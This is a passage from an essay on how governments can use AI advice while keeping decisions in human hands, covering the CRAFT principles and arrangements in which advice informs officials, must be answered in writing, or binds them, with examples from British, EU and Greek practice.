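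The CRAFT principles are for policymakers who use language models and keep the decisions themselves. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, set out five:

- *Control*: officials choose the tool and its task, and keep the ability to work without it.
- *Rigour*: they check its output against original sources and human expertise.
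- *Accountability*: a named person answers for each decision to which the model contributed.
- *Fairness*: they look for people and views that the model has neglected, and consult other sources.
- *Transparency*: they disclose how they used the model, in more detail if it contributed to the substance.

Most of this is sensible for drafting and research. The difficulty is rigour, which assumes that officials, or specialists they can call on, can check the output. If the system's judgment is better than any available specialist's, the specialist may replace right answers with wrong ones. Fourie and colleagues also say that accountability is possible only where control and rigour are already in place, so by their account a minister who can't check the advice can't be fully accountable for it. They compare a language model to a calculator that returns plausible text rather than exact answers.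 The comparison is a useful warning about invented references but a poor description of a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### Advice that informs, must be answered, or binds

A government can give good advice more weight and still make the decision itself. In the weakest arrangement, advice only informs officials' decisions, as COMPAS scores are supposed to do in Wisconsin. Officials can then ignore good advice, or follow bad advice without admitting it.

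Under a stronger arrangement, officials must *answer in writing*. Britain's Climate Change Act requires the government to publish its reasons if it sets a different emissions limit from the one its expert committee recommends. The European Union has a similar procedure for national parliaments that think a proposed law should be left to member states. If enough of them object within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the proposal, though it may still keep it. According to Rost, this first happened in 2012, when 12 parliaments objected to a proposal on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said this was because it lacked political support, not because the Commission accepted the objections. A duty to reply doesn't guarantee that the advice had any influence.

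Requiring officials to respond to advice can also push them towards following it. If a minister must write ten pages to reject an AI system's recommendation but only sign to accept it, a busy minister will accept it. The minister should have to give reasons either way, and say which parts of the decision rest on evidence and which rest on a choice between people's interests. This could work for 50 major decisions a year, but it would be hard to do for 10,000 benefit claims.

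Binding advice can make sense for frequent technical decisions where elected people have set the goal and results arrive quickly. Greece could have required border staff to follow Eva's recommendations on whom to test, since laboratory results would soon have shown if Eva was doing badly. Travellers should still be able to challenge a decision, and staff should be able to act on facts the system lacks. A written answer is better suited to the flood barrier, because the ministry can check parts of the case but the villagers' interests are also at stake. A forecast of how people will react to the capture of their president should only inform the government's decision.

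Binding rules also need a way to lapse. Greece's rule could have applied only while laboratories kept reporting results and Eva kept finding more infections than random testing. If the laboratories had closed, border staff would no longer have had a reason to obey the rule, even if Eva's advice had been as good as before.
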